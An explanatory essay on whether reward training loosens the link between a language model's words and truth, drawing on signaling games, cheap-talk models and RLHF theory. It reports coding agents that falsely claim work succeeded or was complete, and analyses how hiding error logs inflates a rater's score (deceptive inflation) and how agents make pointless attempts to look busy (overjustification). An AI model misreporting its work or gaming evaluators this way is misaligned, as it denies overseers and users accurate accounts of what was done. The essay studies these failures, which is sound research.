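# Can optimization pressure on model outputs erode the link between words and truth?

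## What would it mean for a model's words to come loose from the truth?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that write text a small piece at a time, drawing each piece from probabilities they have learned. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, which teaches it to use words roughly as people do. They then repeatedly adjust it toward outputs that score higher on some reward. This repeated adjustment, called optimization pressure, favors wording that scores well, whether or not it is true. The later training might therefore weaken the link between a model's statements and the facts they describe.

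The question matters most where people read a model's account of something instead of checking for themselves. Developers now give whole programming tasks to coding agents, language models that edit files and run commands over many steps, and then read the agent's written report. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 such reports from real sessions and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the agent's own records. In another session from the same collection, an agent added code to create missing database tables and wrote that the change "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Every database instruction began with a comment, which caused the agent's code to discard it.

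Numbers like these measure how well finished models report. They don't show that reward training made the reports worse, since the same models might have reported just as badly without it.

### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). It scores better the more probability it gave to the token that came next. Truth affects this score only indirectly, since predicting a false sentence that people often write counts as much as predicting a true one.

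In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue this next-token training on a smaller set of prompts paired with good responses, many of them written by people. The model learns to answer the prompt instead of just continuing the text. *Lecture 1* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, gives an example from Tülu 3 405B, a model that has also been through the later stages of training. Given the fragment "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the model writes a complete sentence naming George W. Bush, then adds the dates of both terms.

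In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own outputs, each output receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The model in training is called the policy. It is a probability distribution over outputs $y$ given an input $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$.

The reward can come from people's preferences, and the method is then reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual recipe. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The standard assumption is that the probability of preferring response $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

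$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

In one pair they reproduce, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, mentions that the answer is only as recent as the model's last update, and recommends checking. The person preferred the Ramaphosa response. It was more up to date, but it was also longer and more careful in tone, and we can't tell from a single preference label which of these features led to the choice.

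Reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR) replaces human judgment with an automatic check, such as running a program against tests or comparing a sum with the known result. The reward is often 1 or 0. It is less noisy than human judgment, but Liu and colleagues point out that it usually captures only a narrow notion of quality. Tests of a program, for instance, don't score the agent's description of it.

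Developers often want the reward to improve the model without changing it beyond recognition. They keep a fixed earlier version, the reference model, and measure how far the policy has moved from it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* gives as

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P$ is the policy's distribution and $Q$ is the reference model's. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. If the reference model splits evenly between two answers and the policy always gives one of them, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward.

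### Meaning, truth and information

Take a coding agent whose program works in 80% of tasks. At the end of each task it outputs a single word, "works" or "fails". The state is the fact that the word is about, namely whether the program works. (Textbooks on reinforcement learning use "state" for the situation a model acts in, which is a different thing.)

The word "works" has a conventional meaning, which is whatever a competent reader of English takes it to mean. A particular report is true if the program does work. Information is harder to see from a single report, because it depends on how the agent uses the word across many tasks. The philosopher Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, measures it by how far the use of a signal changes probabilities. Averaged over all states $s$ and utterances $u$, the change is the mutual information:

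$$I(S;U) = \sum_{s,u} P(s,u) \log_2 \frac{P(s \mid u)}{P(s)}$$

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A program with an 80% chance of working leaves a reader with 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so no report on it can carry more than that. Four possible agents, all equally good at coding, differ only in how they report:

| Reporter | Outputs "works" when the code works | Outputs "works" when the code fails | Share of reports that are true | Information carried |
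|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.72 bits |
| Reversed | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.72 bits |
| Constant | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0 bits |
| Fallible but honest | 95% | 10% | 94% | 0.44 bits |

The reversed reporter's output is always false, yet it carries as much information as the accurate reporter's. A reader who knows about the reversal can always tell whether a program works, but one who relies on ordinary English will accept every broken program and reject every working one. Skyrms notes a similar case, in which signals carry the maximum information while the receiver does the wrong thing in every state. The constant reporter's output is true four times in five but carries no information, so a reader who ignored it would know just as much.

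The fallible reporter outputs "works" in 78% of tasks, and in those tasks the chance that the program fails is under 3%. It outputs "fails" in the other 22%, where there is still an 18% chance that the program works. The reader's remaining uncertainty averages 0.28 bits, so the report has removed 0.44 of the original 0.72 bits.

It is difficult to drop meaning and truth and work with information alone, as Birch explains in *Propositional content in signalling systems*. Vervet monkeys have a distinct alarm call for leopards, and occasionally one gives it on seeing a cheetah. We would naturally say that the call was false. But the call is statistically associated with cheetahs in much the same way as with leopards, so the statistics support only the content "leopard or cheetah", which was true. To count a signal as an error, we need a standard for what it means beyond the pattern of its use.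 For English words, that standard is their conventional meaning.

Some philosophers also use the word "information" only for what is true, a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* calls the veridicality thesis. Mutual information does not require truth, as the reversed reporter illustrates.

### How strong is a report as evidence?

Mutual information is an average over all reports. A reader usually has just one report, and for that the likelihood ratio is more convenient. It measures how many times more probable the utterance is if a state holds than if it does not. When the fallible reporter outputs "works", the ratio is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. Multiplying the prior odds that the program works, 4 to 1, by 9.5 gives 38 to 1, so the reader's confidence rises from 80% to about 97%. For the constant reporter the ratio is 1, and confidence stays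 at 80%.

Real agents come close to both. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents control a simulated two-armed robot by writing code, and compared each agent's final claim with a hidden check of the outcome. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 54 of its 55 successful attempts and in 3 of its 20 failures, a likelihood ratio of about 6.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, running in the benchmark's standard software, claimed success in 36 of 37 successes and 13 of 38 failures, a ratio of about 2.8. The samples are small enough that two more false claims from Astra would have brought its ratio below 4.

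A high rate of false claims among failures caps the ratio, even when the rate of claims among successes is unknown. In *RUIBench* (2026), another robot-control benchmark, 82.1% of failed episodes with the agent Claude Code ended in a claim of completion. Even if the agent claimed completion after every success, the ratio would be only 1/0.821, or about 1.2. Such a claim would raise a reader's confidence that the task succeeded from 80% to 83% at most.

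Some real agents give the same report whatever the outcome. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined records of older models, such as GPT-4o, doing everyday tasks with email, payment and shopping apps. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished. Advani had to drop them from the analysis because that entry didn't indicate whether the task had succeeded.

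Words coming loose from the truth is a change, so detecting it takes two measurements, one on the reference model and one on the policy. The choice of measure matters because a score can change even when the quality of the reporting doesn't. Suppose further training raises the share of working programs from 80% to 95%. The constant reporter's words are now true 95% of the time. The accurate reporter's words now carry only 0.29 bits, because there is less uncertainty about whether a program works.

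The likelihood ratio avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on how common each state is. Suppose the fallible reporter goes from outputting "works" in 10% of failures to 40%, a shift that a KL penalty discourages but doesn't rule out. The ratio drops from 9.5 to about 2.4. Yet with 95% of programs now working, a reader who sees "works" can be about 98% confident, slightly more than before, because the improvement in the code hides the much worse reporting. The ratio is imperfect too, because as an agent improves, its remaining failures may be subtler ones that even an honest reporter would miss more often.

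### Which facts can an outsider check?

In a coding agent's report, "This library still supports the old function" is a statement about the world. "I ran the tests and they passed" is about the work done, as is a plain "works". "I chose this fix because the error log pointed to the database" is about the model's own processing. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) makes much the same distinctions, separating false reports of work from hallucinations, which are errors about the world or the input, and from explanations that omit what drove an answer.

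Statements about the world vary the most in how easily they can be checked. Anyone can settle the question about the old function in a minute by looking at the library's documentation, but a forecast or a disputed point of history may have no agreed answer to check against.

Work done is the easiest of the three to check, if someone kept the records. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files, then used the logs to check whether each agent had opened every file. Even with a lenient test that counted one distinctive line as opening a file, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

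A report can mislead without containing a false sentence. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only 10% of its incomplete reviews, against 59% for Claude Opus 5. But Grok disclosed the gap in just 24% of its incomplete reviews, against 41% for Opus, so Opus better served users who needed to know about the missing files.

Records also have limits. Yang and colleagues began with 395 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, but could not classify 56 of them because the logs did not show what state the work had been in. They also separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones, which may turn out to be true, as when an agent writes "works" without running anything.

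Claims about the model's own processing are the hardest to check. A record of the agent's actions can show that it opened the error log before choosing its fix, but not that the log's contents led to the choice. An outsider can delete the error log and run the agent again. If it picks the same fix, its explanation looks doubtful, though it may have reached that fix another way. If it picks a different fix, the error log mattered, but perhaps not for the reason the agent gave.

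## When do signals carry information at all?

The words in a report already have meanings, given to them by speakers of the language. Philosophers and economists who study signaling games start with signals that mean nothing yet and work out when those signals come to carry information. Roughly, it depends on how far the sender and the receiver want the same outcome. Even when they want exactly the same outcome, they can get stuck with signals that carry little or no information.

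### Lewis's signaling game

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), introduced the standard game. As *Communication and Representation* (2020) recounts, Lewis's own example was the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church can see whether the British are coming by land or by sea. Paul Revere can't see the British, but can see how many lanterns the sexton has hung in the belfry, and must warn the countryside about one route or the other. Both want the warning to match the route. Each gets a payoff of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't (the sexton's payoff stands first):

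| | Revere warns "by land" | Revere warns "by sea" |
|---|---|---|
| British come by land | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| British come by sea | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The lanterns appear nowhere in this table. They cost nothing, and they matter only through what Revere does on seeing them.

A strategy for the sexton assigns a number of lanterns to each route, and a strategy for Revere assigns a warning to each number of lanterns. Each of them has four. If the two routes are equally likely, both players can expect these payoffs:

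| Sexton's strategy | Revere: one means land, two means sea | Revere: one means sea, two means land | Revere: always "land" | Revere: always "sea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One if by land, two if by sea | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two if by land, one if by sea | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. The two combinations with a payoff of 1 are equilibria, which Lewis called signaling systems. Four more equilibria are in the bottom right corner, where the sexton always hangs the same number of lanterns and Revere always gives the same warning. Revere can learn nothing from the lanterns, and the sexton has no reason to vary them because Revere isn't responding. These are called pooling equilibria. The sexton could also choose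 the number of lanterns by flipping a coin each night, which would be equally uninformative. The other combinations with a payoff of 1/2 aren't equilibria. For example, if the sexton always hangs one lantern while Revere follows the usual code, the sexton can double the payoff by following it too.

Success in this game guarantees that the signals are informative. Revere has only the lanterns to go on, so he can be right more often than a fixed guess would be only if the lanterns vary with the route. If he is always right, the lanterns carry the full bit of information about which route the British took. But success doesn't determine which signal means what. If both players swap one lantern and two in their strategies, every payoff stays the same. Two lanterns then mean "by land", and Revere isn't misled because he has switched along with the sender.

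With three states, three signals and three acts, communication can also partly fail. Suppose the sender uses signals A and B interchangeably in state 1, and signal C in both states 2 and 3. The receiver chooses act 1 after A or B, and flips a coin between acts 2 and 3 after C. If the states are equally likely, the sender and receiver succeed two thirds of the time, and the signals carry about 0.92 of a possible 1.58 bits.

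This is a partial pooling equilibrium, and it is hard to leave because the sender and receiver would have to change together. They could do better by using B, which is only a synonym of A, for state 3. But if only the sender switches, the receiver still answers B with act 1, so they always fail in state 3, where the coin flip used to succeed half the time. If only the receiver switches, answering B with act 3, they fail whenever the sender uses B for state 1.

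### Language as a convention

Lewis used games like this to answer the philosopher W. V. Quine's objection to the common view that language rests on convention. Conventions seem to be agreements, but people would already have needed a language to agree on the first one.

Lewis replied that a convention doesn't need an agreement. It is a regularity in behavior that solves a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. In Lewis's hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, local telephone calls used to cut off without warning after three minutes. Residents soon developed a habit where the original caller called back while the other person waited. The opposite habit would have worked almost as well, and could have become the convention if enough people had started with it. *Convention for One Thought* (2026), which argues that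 even a single person can have conventions with their past and future selves, describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view.

In *Convention*, Lewis held that a convention of truthfulness in a language is what makes a population speakers of that language. His 1975 essay "Languages and Language" changed this to a convention of truthfulness and trust. Being truthful in a language, in the definition that *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) quotes, means trying never to utter sentences that are not true in it. Trust, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, means believing whatever the sentences one hears mean in that language. Speakers' truthfulness gives listeners a reason to believe what they hear, and listeners' trust gives speakers who want to get something across a reason to use sentences as their listeners will understand them.

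In *Language Use Without Trust*, Schwarz questions whether Lewis had good reason to add trust. If everyone expects speakers to utter only truths, listeners already seem to have enough reason to believe them. But the lantern game gives some support to Lewis's revision. If Revere ignores the belfry, the sexton achieves nothing by hanging the lanterns truthfully, and the two do no better than if they were pooling.

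The arbitrary part of the convention is the choice of language. The alternative to being truthful in Welsh is being truthful in English or some other language, not lying in Welsh. Lewis remarks that someone who lies in Welsh still uses Welsh but violates its convention.

All of this assumes that people mostly gain from understanding one another. Amadae, who contrasts Lewis with the philosopher John Searle, points out that on Lewis's view people signal truthfully because their interests align, and can deceive one another when their interests only partly align.

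### Do learners find a signaling system?

Lewis's players reason about what others expect. *Communication and Representation* notes that Skyrms later showed signaling can also evolve by natural selection, even in organisms with little or no psychology. But selection or trial and error won't necessarily reach the best equilibrium, and the mathematical results depend heavily on the number of states and how likely each one is.

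The most favorable result is for the simplest game, which Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues studied in *Learning to signal*. Two players learn by drawing balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each of two states, and each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. In each round, a fair coin determines the state. The sender draws a ball from that state's urn and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball from that signal's urn and takes the act marked on it. If the act matches the state, each player puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind. Otherwise, they only put the balls back.

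Suppose that in the first round the state is 1, the sender draws A and the receiver guesses 1. The next time state 1 comes up, the sender will draw A with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, and the receiver, on seeing A, will guess 1 with probability 2/3. Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the players' success rate approaches 100% as they keep playing. They are equally likely to end up with "A for 1, B for 2" or the opposite code.

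Why don't they get stuck in pooling? Write $x_{1A}$ for the share of the sender's balls that are A balls in the urn for state 1, and so on for the rest. The proof follows the quantity

$$Q = x_{1A}\,x_{2B} - x_{1B}\,x_{2A}$$

which is zero when the sender's signals are unrelated to the state, positive when the players lean toward "A for 1", and negative when they lean toward the opposite code. After the single success above, $Q$ is $\frac{2}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{5} - \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{5} = 0.04$. Whenever $Q$ differs from zero, learning on average pushes it further away, until the code is perfect. So any slight association between states and signals tends to grow, and chance alone is enough to create one.

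This proof assumes two equally likely states and two signals. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) extends the analysis to any number of states and signals. The expected payoff still rises on average and settles, but it may settle below the maximum. With four equally likely states and four signals, for example, the players may end up using two signals for one state and sharing a single signal between two others. They then succeed only three quarters of the time, however long they practice.

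Unequal probabilities can cause trouble even with two states. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, review the results for the replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in a very large population. If $x_i$ is the share of the population using strategy $i$, it changes at the rate

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(\text{payoff of strategy } i - \text{average payoff})$$

so strategies that do better than average spread. With two equally likely states, almost every starting mix of strategies leads to a signaling system. If one state is more likely, a whole region of starting mixes leads instead to receivers who always choose the act that suits the likelier state. With three or more states, there is always a region that leads to partial pooling.

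The likelihood ratio helps explain why equal probabilities are a special case. When two states are equally likely, a signal that favors one even slightly is worth acting on. If the states have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a receiver does better by ignoring any signal that favors the rare state by less than 4 to 1. Receivers therefore gain by ignoring senders whose signals are still only weakly informative, and once nobody listens, senders gain nothing by becoming more informative.

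Random changes of strategy, or mutations, can move a population out of an outcome with basically no communication. For two unequally likely states, Huttegger and colleagues report that almost all populations reach a signaling system if senders and receivers mutate at the same rate. If receivers mutate much less often than senders, the outcome with basically no communication can remain stable.

The world may also change while the players are learning. In the urn model, each new ball matters less as the urns fill up, so old habits become hard to change. *Learning to signal in a dynamic world* (2012) describes a game in which the right act for each state changes over time. Players who learn by plain reinforcement fail to learn to signal in this game. Those who give less weight to the past succeed, but their code drifts.

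### What happens when interests differ?

So far sender and receiver have wanted the same thing. Huttegger and colleagues give a small example in which they don't. The receiver wants the act to match the state, while the sender would always like the act High, or at least never prefers Low (the sender's payoff stands first):

| | Act High | Act Low |
|---|---|---|
| State High (probability 40%) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
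| State Low (probability 60%) | 1, 0 | 0.8, 1 |

If the sender reported honestly and the receiver acted on the report, the sender would average 0.88 and the receiver 1. But if the receiver believes every report, the sender can raise its average to 1 by always reporting High. The receiver then has no reason to listen and always chooses Low, which leaves the sender with 0.48 and the receiver with 0.6. Both do worse than under honesty, but the game has no other kind of equilibrium.

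Small populations can escape this much of the time. In a model where individuals copy successful strategies and only rarely try new ones, the population spent 57% of its time signaling perfectly and 19% in equilibrium. A sender gains 0.40 by moving from pooling to honesty but only 0.12 by cheating in an honest population, so the population moves into honesty by chance more easily than out of it. The effect weakens as the population grows.

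Conflicting interests can also remove some distinctions from signals and leave others. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes a game with three states. In state 3, both sides want the same act. In states 1 and 2, the act that exactly fits the state gives the receiver 10 and the sender 2, while a compromise act gives the receiver 8 and the sender 10. The sender therefore uses one signal for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3. When the receiver gets the first signal, it can't tell whether the state is 1 or 2, so it chooses the compromise. Both signals are accurate, but the first omits the detail that the receiver would have used against the sender's interest.

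### Cheap talk with a biased sender

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel used a model to work out how much detail survives in cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, bind nobody and can't be verified.

Suppose a department head knows how much money a project needs. The amount $t$ lies between 0 and 1 million, with every value equally likely. The finance office doesn't know $t$, hears the head's request, and sets a budget $a$. The office wants the budget to equal the need, so its loss is $(a - t)^2$. The head wants a little more than the project needs, so the head's loss is $(a - t - b)^2$, where $b$ is the head's bias.

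Reports can't stay exact if there is any bias. If $b = 0.1$ and the office took the head's figures at face value, the head would ask for 0.1 too much. The office would learn to subtract 0.1, and the head would then add 0.2.

Vaguer reports can survive. Suppose the head says only "small" or "large", with the dividing line at $c$. The office's best response to each is the midpoint of the range it covers, so "small" gets a budget of $c/2$ and "large" gets $(1+c)/2$. A head whose project needs exactly $c$ must be indifferent between the two, or heads near the line would switch to the other word. That head's ideal budget, $c + b$, therefore lies halfway between the two budgets on offer:

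$$c + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2} + \frac{1+c}{2}\right) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{c}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

For $b = 0.1$, the line falls at 0.3, and the budgets are 0.15 and 0.65. A head who needs 0.29 would like 0.39. That is 0.24 from the small budget and 0.26 from the large one, so the head honestly says "small".

Could the head use three words? The same reasoning at each dividing line makes every interval $4b$ wider than the one below it. With $b = 0.1$, three intervals would be more than 0, 0.4 and 0.8 wide, which adds up to more than 1.2 and doesn't fit. So two words are the most that this bias allows. Once $b$ reaches 1/4, even the second interval would have to be more than 1 wide, and no informative equilibrium is left. The most informative equilibrium for several values of the bias looks like this:

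| Bias $b$ | Dividing lines | Information carried | Office's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 1.40 bits | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.88 bits | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | none | 0 bits | 0.083 |

The intervals are uneven because the head is tempted to exaggerate in only one direction. At $b = 0.1$, "small" narrows the need to a range of width 0.3, while "large" narrows it only to a range of width 0.7. A report that goes against the sender's bias is therefore more precise.

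The head loses from this too. With $b = 0.1$, the head's expected loss is 0.041. It would be 0.093 if the office ignored every request, and only 0.010 if the head could be held to exact reports. Even the two words aren't guaranteed, because an equilibrium in which the office ignores the head always exists, whatever the bias.

### How much common interest does communication need?

Crawford and Sobel assume a single scale and a constant bias, but most conflicts of interest are less regular. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, looked for a more general pattern in randomly generated games. Each game had three equally likely states and three acts, with payoffs for both players drawn from the whole numbers between 0 and 99. Signals had no direct effect on payoffs. To measure common interest, they compared how the two players ranked each pair of acts in each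 state. The score runs from 0, where the rankings are reversed in every state, to 1, where they always agree. They searched 1,500 games at each level of common interest for equilibria in which the receiver's acts carried some information about the state, which can happen only if the sender's signals are informative and the receiver uses them.

The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with common interest. There was no threshold below which communication was impossible, although at low levels of common interest only a small minority of games allowed it. Even with full agreement, the share did not reach 100%, because in about one in nine of those games the same act was best in every state and the receiver had no need for the signal.

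A few games allowed communication even with a score of 0. In one, both players rank the same act second in state 1. That act gives each player 5, while each player's favorite would give that player 6. Their rankings are opposed, but they still share a strong interest in that compromise. In equilibrium, the signals carry 0.67 of a possible 1.58 bits. The equilibrium is fragile because the receiver could stop using the signals without lowering its payoff. A score built from rankings alone misses shared interests of this kind, so these cases don't show that signaling can survive pure conflict. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez don't claim that it can in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

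Their search also shows only that informative equilibria exist, and learners may fail to reach them. In *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015) followed up by modeling how signaling evolves and found that the level of common interest strongly predicts how much information players actually transfer.

No informative equilibrium exists under pure conflict, but Huttegger and colleagues describe populations that never settle into equilibrium. Receivers begin to rely on a signal, senders exploit them, receivers stop relying on it, and the cycle starts again with another pattern. During each cycle, the signals carry information until the other side adapts.

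## Who plays the listener when a language model is trained?

In a signaling game, the receiver turns a signal into an act, and the act determines what both players earn. In training, the policy is the sender, its output is the signal, and the listener is whatever turns that output into a reward. The listener may be another model that is learning at the same time, a judge that reads in a fixed way, or a program that checks the final result. The reward depends on something different in each case, so training reinforces different uses of words.

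### A listener that learns alongside the speaker

Take the coding agent that ends each task with "works" or "fails". Suppose a reviewing model reads that word, sees nothing else, and decides whether to release the program or send it back. Both models earn 1 when a working program goes out or a broken one goes back, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts them together. If the agent outputs word $u$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(u \mid s)$, and the reviewer responds with act $a$ with probability $\rho(a \mid u)$, the expected reward is

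$$\sum_{s,u,a} P(s)\,\pi(u \mid s)\,\rho(a \mid u)\,R(s,a)$$

Like the lanterns in Lewis's game, the word $u$ only connects the state to the act. If both models swap "works" and "fails", the reward doesn't change. The same is true of any other relabeling that both models adopt, including one that replaces English with arbitrary strings.

This reward favors informative words, but it doesn't favor English over other codes. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites experiments in which jointly trained agents invented their own codes or changed the meanings of existing words.

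### A judge with a fixed reading

In RLHF the listener is a human rater, or a reward model that predicts raters' choices, and it interprets words the same way while the policy changes. An agent that swapped "works" and "fails" would lose reward whenever the listener could see how the program did. The policy therefore has to use words with the meaning the listener gives them, which may differ from their conventional meaning. If a reward model scores "production-ready" highly on any tidy-looking program, the policy can earn that score with programs that aren't ready for production.

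A fixed reading keeps words true only where the judge can tell true from false. Let $r(u,s)$ be the judge's score for output $u$ in state $s$, and suppose the judge can't tell states $s_1$ and $s_2$ apart. Then

$$r(u,s_1) = r(u,s_2) \text{ for every } u, \quad\text{so}\quad \arg\max_u r(u,s_1) = \arg\max_u r(u,s_2)$$

Any output that maximizes reward in one state also maximizes it in the other, so the policy can use the same output in both without losing reward.

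Suppose a rater reads the code and the report but can't see whether the program works, and gives "works" a score of 0.8 and "fails" a score of 0.3. The best policy outputs "works" every time, which makes it the constant reporter, whose word has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the two words scored the same, an honest agent could stay honest without losing reward.

Catching some of the false claims may not be enough to discourage them. If the rater catches a share $d$ of them and scores those 0, claiming that a broken program works still scores $0.8(1-d)$ on average. Admitting failure, which scores 0.3, does better only if the rater catches more than 62.5% of false claims. If each caught claim scored −1 instead, catching 28% would be enough.

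Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove a more formal version. Their supervisor lacks the resources to verify a plausible answer, so it gives the same reward whether the answer is grounded or invented. Equal rewards don't train the policy to distinguish the two cases, but they also don't erase a distinction that the model already makes or learns elsewhere, so the paper's conclusion that the policy "must converge to the same behavior in both cases" is too strong. Mason and Anand also remark that supervisors tend to prefer a plausible answer to an admission of ignorance. Where that happens, the reward does push the model toward invention.

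### What if the judge sees part of what happened?

Raters usually see something, and guess the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF then favors. An episode $s$, meaning everything that happens during one task, has a true score $G(s)$. The rater sees only an observation $O(s)$, forms a belief $B$ about which episodes could have produced it, and judges by the expected score:

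$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as if they reflected the true score. It therefore trains the policy to maximize the average apparent score, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the average true score, $J$, which the developer wanted.

An episode's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent score exceeds its true score, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the shortfall in the other direction. Averaged over a policy's episodes, these are $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures, each relative to some reference policy:

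- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher $\bar{E}^+$ and a higher apparent score.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower $\bar{E}^-$ and a lower true score.

Emmons, a co-author, illustrated both with a child told to clean the house when Filan interviewed him in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. Deceptive inflation is sweeping dirt under the couch. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents, who are trying to watch television, notice the work. Neither definition requires intent to deceive, since trial and error can find behavior that misleads a rater even if the agent has no model of the rater's mind.

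The theorem concerns a policy with the best possible apparent score whose true score is not the best possible. Compared with a truly optimal policy that looks worse to the rater, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For every episode, the apparent score minus the true score equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, so on average

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

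Moving from the policy that maximizes the true score $J$ to the one that maximizes the apparent score $J_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side grows. The right side must grow too, which means that $\bar{E}^+$ rises, $\bar{E}^-$ falls, or both. A rise in $\bar{E}^+$ with a higher apparent score is deceptive inflation, and a fall in $\bar{E}^-$ with a lower true score is overjustification.

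In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure costs 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a failure that it hides this way costs a further point. The rater sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent never tried or it failed and hid the errors. The table gives average scores for two settings, where "suspicion" is the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log is silent:

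| After installing the drivers, the agent | True score (50% chance of success) | Apparent score (50% suspicion) | True score (10% chance of success) | Apparent score (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If trying CUDA has even odds of success, the best policy is to try it and log any errors, but hiding the errors looks better to the rater. A logged failure scores −4. A hidden failure is really worth −5, but the rater scores it −2 because they think the agent may simply have stopped. RLHF therefore favors hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation. To reverse this, the rater would need to be more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

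If an installation has only a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after the drivers and not attempt it. But a suspicious rater takes the lack of further output in the log as a sign of a hidden failure. RLHF then favors attempting the installation just to put the failure on record. This behavior, called overjustification, loses the agent 3.5 points on average.

The theorem assumes that the events in an episode fully determine what the rater sees. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who follows the standard preference formula, with apparent scores in place of rewards. Lang and colleagues leave out agents that directly influence what the rater observes, for example by telling the rater how the work went. The theorem can still cover a written report if we count the report's text as part of the episode. The rater then sees the word "works" and has to guess whether the program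 works.

The gap between $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ also depends on the assumption that the rater doesn't know how the agent behaves. Lang and colleagues show that the gap disappears if the rater knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly. Suppose the agent in the even-odds setting always tries CUDA and hides errors. A rater who knew this would recognize every silent log as a failure, value the strategy at its true 3 points, and prefer open logging. But if the rater were equally suspicious of an agent that honestly stopped, it would misjudge that agent badly. Filan points out that the rater needs beliefs that match the policy those beliefs produce, which is a hard problem. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), models the rater's beliefs about particular features of what happened.

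### A checker of final results

In RLVR an automatic check replaces the judge. Suppose a prompt $x$ has the correct answer $y$. The model writes a chain of thought $z$, meaning the text before its final answer, and then answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer 0, the expected reward on this prompt is

$$\sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

Rewarding answers that pass a check pushes the model's answers toward the truth, or at least toward whatever the check accepts. The chain of thought affects the reward only through the answer, so if garbled text leads to the right answer as often as a clear explanation does, it gets as much reward.

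Sullivan and Koller formalize this observation as a theorem. They measure language drift by the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, and prove that it can grow without limit during training even if the expected reward never falls. The theorem shows how much drift is possible under the reward, but not how much to expect in practice.

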